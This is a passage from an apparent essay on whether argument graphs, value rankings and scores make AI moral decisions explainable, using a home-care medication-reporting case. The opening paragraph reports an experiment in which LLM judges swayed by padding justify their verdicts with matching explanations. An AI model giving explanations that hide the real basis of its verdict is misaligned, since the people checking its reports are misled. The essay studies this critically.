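Another experiment padded one summary with redundant text. Among judges that answered straight away, the padding shifted 4 to 11 percentage points of verdicts towards the longer summary, and 30% to 55% of their explanations used language that matched the padding, such as praise for detail. Asking the judges to consider the four criteria before deciding, without fixing their notes first, increased the shift to between 9 and 14 points and the share of matching explanations to between 48% and 70%. With fixed notes, the shift was at most 2 points.

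This is a concern for systems such as ARGORA, in which Jin and colleagues average separate ratings for relevance, evidence and logic. Named criteria make a score look more principled, but they can also give a model more ways to justify a preference that came from elsewhere. Tapwal and colleagues tested only summaries and report no confidence intervals, so their exact figures may not carry over to arguments.

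ArgEval would be the easiest argument system to test in these ways, because researchers could alter and rescore every argument in its graphs, then correct the suspicious ones before any doctor used the system. For ArgLLM, tests on past cases could estimate how often the scores are wrong, but a patient who wants to know about a particular score of 0.8 would need someone to run a new test on that graph.

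## Moral decisions, where the weights are the judgement

Most of the tests described so far relied on known answers. When ArgLLM called a true claim false, researchers knew that something in the graph was wrong. Even for brain tumours, an oncologist had helped write reference labels.

Nobody has such labels for the medication case. Two doctors could agree on every fact about the patient and still disagree about whether the assistant should report him. One of them may be right, but there is no agreed way to find out which, so nobody can show by counting errors that 0.8 was too high a score for the health argument.

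Scores also mean something different in a moral case. A score of 0.7 for the argument that no study has shown milk to help a cough is an estimate about evidence, and better evidence could show that it was wrong. Scoring health at 0.8 and confidentiality at 0.6 is a judgement that health matters more here. If the root score is 0.5 and there are no other arguments, that judgement settles the moral question, and the formula only converts it into "tell the doctor". The critics' objection is strongest in moral cases because the graph doesn't explain why health matters more, which is what a patient would want to know.

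### Attacks that fail

An older kind of argument graph makes this judgement explicit. Bench-Capon's *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (2003) is about disputes in law and ethics, where the arguments on both sides may be sound. For example, some people want higher taxes to promote equality, and others want lower taxes to promote enterprise. Each side may accept that the other's policy would work and that its aim is good, and disagree only about which aim matters more.

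In a value-based argumentation framework, each argument promotes a value, such as equality or health. An audience ranks these values, and the framework uses no scores. An argument defeats one it attacks unless the audience ranks the attacked argument's value higher, so it does so even if both arguments promote the same value or the audience hasn't ranked their values. The audience can accept a set of arguments if no member defeats another and every argument that defeats a member is defeated by some member.

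In the medication case, the health argument (tell the doctor) and the confidentiality argument (keep quiet) attack each other. If the audience ranks health higher, only the health argument's attack succeeds, and the assistant tells the doctor. If the audience ranks confidentiality higher, the assistant keeps quiet. Without a ranking, both attacks succeed. *Value-based Argumentation*, an overview of the field, explains how standard methods handle this dilemma. A cautious method accepts neither argument, while a more permissive one allows either but gives no reason to choose one over the other.

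The ranking alone therefore determines the verdict. This was also true of the version with scores, though less obviously. With one argument on each side and a root score of 0.5, DF-QuAD gives the same verdict whether the arguments score 0.8 against 0.6 or 0.61 against 0.6.

*Formalizing value-guided argumentation for ethical systems design* (Verheij, 2016) gets the same result by ranking whole outcomes. A driver can maximise speed, maximise safety or not drive at all. If the driver drives, the system concludes "maximise speed" or "maximise safety", whichever ranks higher. If they rank equally, it can draw either conclusion, but not both together.

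### Conclusions that survive every ranking

Some moral conclusions do not depend on the ranking. Bench-Capon discusses a case in which Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin in an accident. About to fall into a coma, he enters the house of Carla, another diabetic, while she is out and uses some of her insulin. The first argument is that Hal was justified because he was saving his life. The second attacks the first on the grounds that he infringed Carla's property rights. The third attacks the second on the grounds that he has not infringed her rights if he compensates her.

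An audience that ranks life above property accepts that Hal was justified, because the property argument's attack fails. An audience that ranks property above life reaches the same conclusion, because the compensation argument defeats the property argument. Both audiences also accept that Hal should compensate Carla.

A fourth argument is that nobody should die for being poor, so Hal could have taken the insulin even if he couldn't pay, and therefore he need not pay now. This argument promotes life and attacks the one about compensation. The attack succeeds only if the audience ranks life above property. Everyone still agrees that Hal could take the insulin, but whether he owes Carla anything depends on that ranking.

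Bench-Capon treats facts as if they were a value that every audience must rank first, because preferring life to property is "a matter of choice" while denying a fact is wishful thinking. In the medication case, if the doctor had ordered the patient to stop taking the pills, that fact would defeat the health argument for every audience. The confidentiality argument would then have no successful attacker, and the assistant should keep quiet whichever value ranks higher. Someone could check that part of the decision against the medical record.

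An advantage of a formal graph is that a program can find out which conclusions are in dispute by trying every strict ranking of the values. There are only two rankings for two values, six for three and 120 for five, but Bench-Capon expects most disputes to involve few values.

### Two weights for each reason

A ranking of values is cruder than a set of scores. If health always outranks confidentiality, the assistant will report a missed vitamin tablet as readily as a missed dose of insulin. Scores can reflect how much is at stake, but then someone or something has to judge each case.

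One score per argument may not be enough. *Balancing for Agent Decision Making through Argumentation* (Yu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) formalises an ethical theory by Tucker that gives each reason two weights. The justifying weight helps to make an option permissible, and the requiring weight helps to make the alternative impermissible. An option is permissible against an alternative if the justifying weight for it is at least as great as the requiring weight for the alternative.

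In one of Tucker's examples, someone can save a child from a burning building only by getting severely burned. Avoiding the burns has a justifying weight of 500 and a requiring weight of 0, while saving the child has 100 of each. Staying outside is permissible because its justifying weight of 500 exceeds the requiring weight of 100 for saving the child, and going in is permissible because its justifying weight of 100 exceeds the requiring weight of 0 for avoiding the burns. If each side had only a single score, 500 against 100, the person would seem to have to stay outside.

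Yu and colleagues also work through a custody case. The child has a stronger bond with the father, a reason with a justifying weight of 7 and a requiring weight of 3. The mother lives in a better school district, a reason with a justifying weight of 6 and a requiring weight of 2. Giving custody to either parent is permissible because the justifying weight for each is at least the requiring weight for the other. The method then compares the margins between these weights, which are 7 − 2 = 5 for the father and 6 − 3 = 3 for the mother, so the father gets custody. If the school district had a justifying weight of 9, the mother's margin would be 6 and she would get custody.

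The facts of the case don't determine whether that weight should be 6 or 9. Yu and colleagues present their numbers as "illustrative and normative", not as measurements. When they add shared custody as a third option, the example needs twelve numbers. Their method shows more of the judgement than a single score does, but it also leaves more numbers to justify. In a custody case, that task falls to the judge, who has a legal duty to give reasons.

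### Who supplies the ranking

Bench-Capon takes the ranking from an audience. For the home-care assistant, the audience could be the clinic that runs it, which might publish a rule that health comes before confidentiality. A patient who wants to know why health counted for more can then ask the clinic.

The patient can know what decided his case even if the clinic gives a poor answer or its staff misreport their motives, as people often do. The clinic set the ranking in advance and applies it to everyone, as a bank does with an income limit.

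Past decisions can also supply a ranking. Verheij works through seven New York cases, decided between 1938 and 1963, about which place's law to apply. In accident cases, the courts at first used the law of the place of the accident. In the last case, two New Yorkers had had an accident in Ontario, and the court applied the law of the place with the strongest connection to the dispute. Verheij ranks this landmark case above the other six, so its rule becomes the conclusion for accident cases. Anyone who asks why can read the court's explanation that Ontario's only connection was that the accident happened to occur there.

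None of this shows which ranking is right. In *A Review of AI Agent Reasoning with Values*, Morgan and Wyner review 57 papers on the subject to examine how a system can act on values once the relevant people have chosen them. The field mostly takes that choice for granted, but if people made it, they can at least be asked about it.

Several parties may have a claim to make the moral judgement. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019) describes a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana and must decide whether to alert the police. The family, the manufacturer and the legal system each supply norms, and each norm promotes one or more values. The norms lead to two internally consistent positions, one for alerting the police and one against. The system picks the position whose values rank higher, in an order that puts legality first and health last.

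The ranking alone doesn't settle the decision, because each position promotes several values and the system needs a rule for comparing sets of them. One rule requires the winning side to have, for each value on the losing side, a value ranked at least as high. Legality outranks everything else, so the house alerts the police. Another rule looks for a value on one side that is ranked at least as low as every value on the other. Both sides include health, the lowest value, so the result is a tie. People who agree on the order of values could still disagree about the verdict if they prefer different rules.

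Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *The Jiminy Advisor*, avoid a fixed ranking of values because the stakeholders may never agree on one. If the stakeholders' separate recommendations conflict, their system tries three ways of resolving the dilemma, in order:

1. It puts all the stakeholders' arguments into one graph, where some may defeat others.
2. It pools their norms, so that one stakeholder's norm can supply a premise for another's.
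3. It applies rules that say which stakeholder takes priority in the circumstances.

The main example is a smart speaker that records its users and detects a serious threat to society. Combining the stakeholders' arguments leaves two positions: protect the users' privacy, or collect data without permission and report the threat. Pooling their norms then produces an argument that no stakeholder could have made alone. Under the manufacturer's norm, being registered in Norway counts as doing business there, and under the law's norm, such businesses must comply with European data protection rules. The new argument makes the dilemma worse, leaving three positions instead of two. In a variant where the law instead permits such businesses not to protect users' privacy, pooling the norms resolves the dilemma.

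In the main example, the priority rules determine the decision. The law outranks the manufacturer when a device collects data, and it outranks the user when the device detects a threat. The speaker reports the threat and complies with the law, including the data protection rules.

A home-care version might resolve the medication case without any ranking. The patient's norms could require the assistant to keep his confidences but permit it to share anything he has consented to share. Under the clinic's norms, signing the care plan could count as consent to share missed doses. If he signed, the two together permit the assistant to tell the doctor. The patient may object that he never understood the form that way, but he knows that the norm to challenge is the clinic's.

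*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) points out that an artificial agent may have to decide in real time. The stakeholders can't take part in each decision, so Jiminy works from a symbolic representation of their norms. Each stakeholder is responsible for its own norms, which the others can inspect. The priority rules are less well accounted for, because Liao and colleagues take them as given. A user who wants to know why the law outranked the household would have to ask whoever wrote those rules.

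When a language model supplies the ranking or the scores, no person can explain why each value got its weight. The patient can ask the model why health got 0.8, but its answer is free text that isn't guaranteed to be faithful. The clinic can explain why it bought the system, but not why the model produced 0.8. The step that builds the graph therefore has the same explanation problem that the graph was meant to solve.

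Training a scoring model on moral decisions, as Freedman and colleagues did on factual claims, would not solve this. Someone would have to label thousands of cases "tell" or "don't tell", and the labellers would then be the audience without ever having declared a ranking.

A better design might have the model write the arguments but use the clinic's ranking of values. The model would still have some influence on the verdict, since it would decide which value each argument promotes. If it labelled the argument for telling the doctor as promoting staff convenience instead of health, the clinic's ranking could produce the opposite verdict. *Arguments about Values* (Verheij, 2013) proposes a way to represent arguments about whether accepting an argument promotes or demotes a value, so people could dispute these labels too. A nurse could check such a label by reading the sentence beside it.

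### Checking a model's moral explanations with a solver

In Logic-Explainer, an early system, a language model writes moral explanations and a formal program evaluates them. Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Ethical Explanations of Large Language Models through Iterative Symbolic Refinement*, gave GPT-3.5 Turbo statements such as "I crushed the frog". The model named the moral norm that the act violated and listed facts explaining why. It then translated the facts into a logical language, and a solver tried to prove a violation from them. If the proof failed or reached a different violation, the system kept only the facts used in the proof, prompted the model for missing ones and let it revise its answer.

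Quan and colleagues call an explanation valid if the solver derives the violation given in the model's output. On 166 easier statements, 22.9% of ordinary chain-of-thought explanations were valid, compared with 65.1% from Logic-Explainer after three rounds of revision. On 145 harder statements, the figures were 10.3% and 55.2%. The solver also removed facts that the proof did not need. These appeared in 86.6% of the valid explanations for the easier statements before revision and in 4.6% after three rounds.

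Valid explanations can still reach the wrong conclusion. Logic-Explainer scored about 58 at identifying the violation, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with human labels. Chain of thought scored 54 and people scored 84. A current model would probably do better than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but a valid proof could still lead to the wrong moral judgement.

The frog example shows how large that gap can be. People supplied the rule that physically harming an animal violates the norm of care. The model supplied the facts that a frog is an animal, that crushing is compression and that compression is a pushing force. The solver then linked "pushing force" to "physical harm" because the two phrases had similar numerical representations, with a score of 0.823. The moral judgement therefore depends, again, on an unexplained number. By the same reasoning, gently pushing a frog off a road could count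 as harming it.

Logic-Explainer also doesn't address the hardest part of the medication case, which is that telling the doctor might violate one norm and keeping quiet might violate another. It doesn't rank the norms, so it can't choose between them, and Quan and colleagues acknowledge that it can't reason precisely about dilemmas.

A valid explanation may not be the source of the judgement either. To build a collection of explanations, Quan and colleagues gave the system the violation that human annotators had already chosen, so the explanations played no part in the annotators' judgements, though they may justify them well. The solver verified 247 of the 311 explanations, and the researchers added sentences to the rest to make them valid.

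### Whether a visible weight is better than a hidden one

Defenders of argument graphs can reply that a visible weight is useful even if nobody can explain it. If an assistant writes in its chain of thought that it considered both health and privacy and decided to tell the doctor, the patient can't see how close the decision was. If the graph shows a weight of 0.8 for health and 0.6 for privacy, he can argue that his privacy deserved more and work out how much more it would have needed to change the decision. Two people who accept the same arguments and disagree only about their weights also know exactly what they disagree about, which is where Bench-Capon thinks persuasion should begin.

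Visible weights also allow some checks that don't require knowing the correct weights. An auditor could collect the scores from a thousand cases and check whether the assistant rates confidentiality lower for patients with a criminal record. Even people who disagree about how much confidentiality matters could agree that an old theft conviction should not make it matter less.

This is a good reply, and it gives argument graphs a real advantage over free text in moral cases. But it assumes that the score measures what it is labelled as measuring. If the conviction raised the health score, a patient who argues about the importance of health is arguing about the wrong thing.

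Someone must also be willing to defend a visible weight. The clinic could do this by reviewing the weights the model proposes, rejecting any that its staff can't defend and publishing the rest with reasons. Nobody would know how the model had arrived at the weights, but the patient could dispute them with the clinic. This is feasible for a short ranking of values or for scores fixed in advance, as in ArgEval, but much harder for ArgLLM, which produces new scores for every patient.
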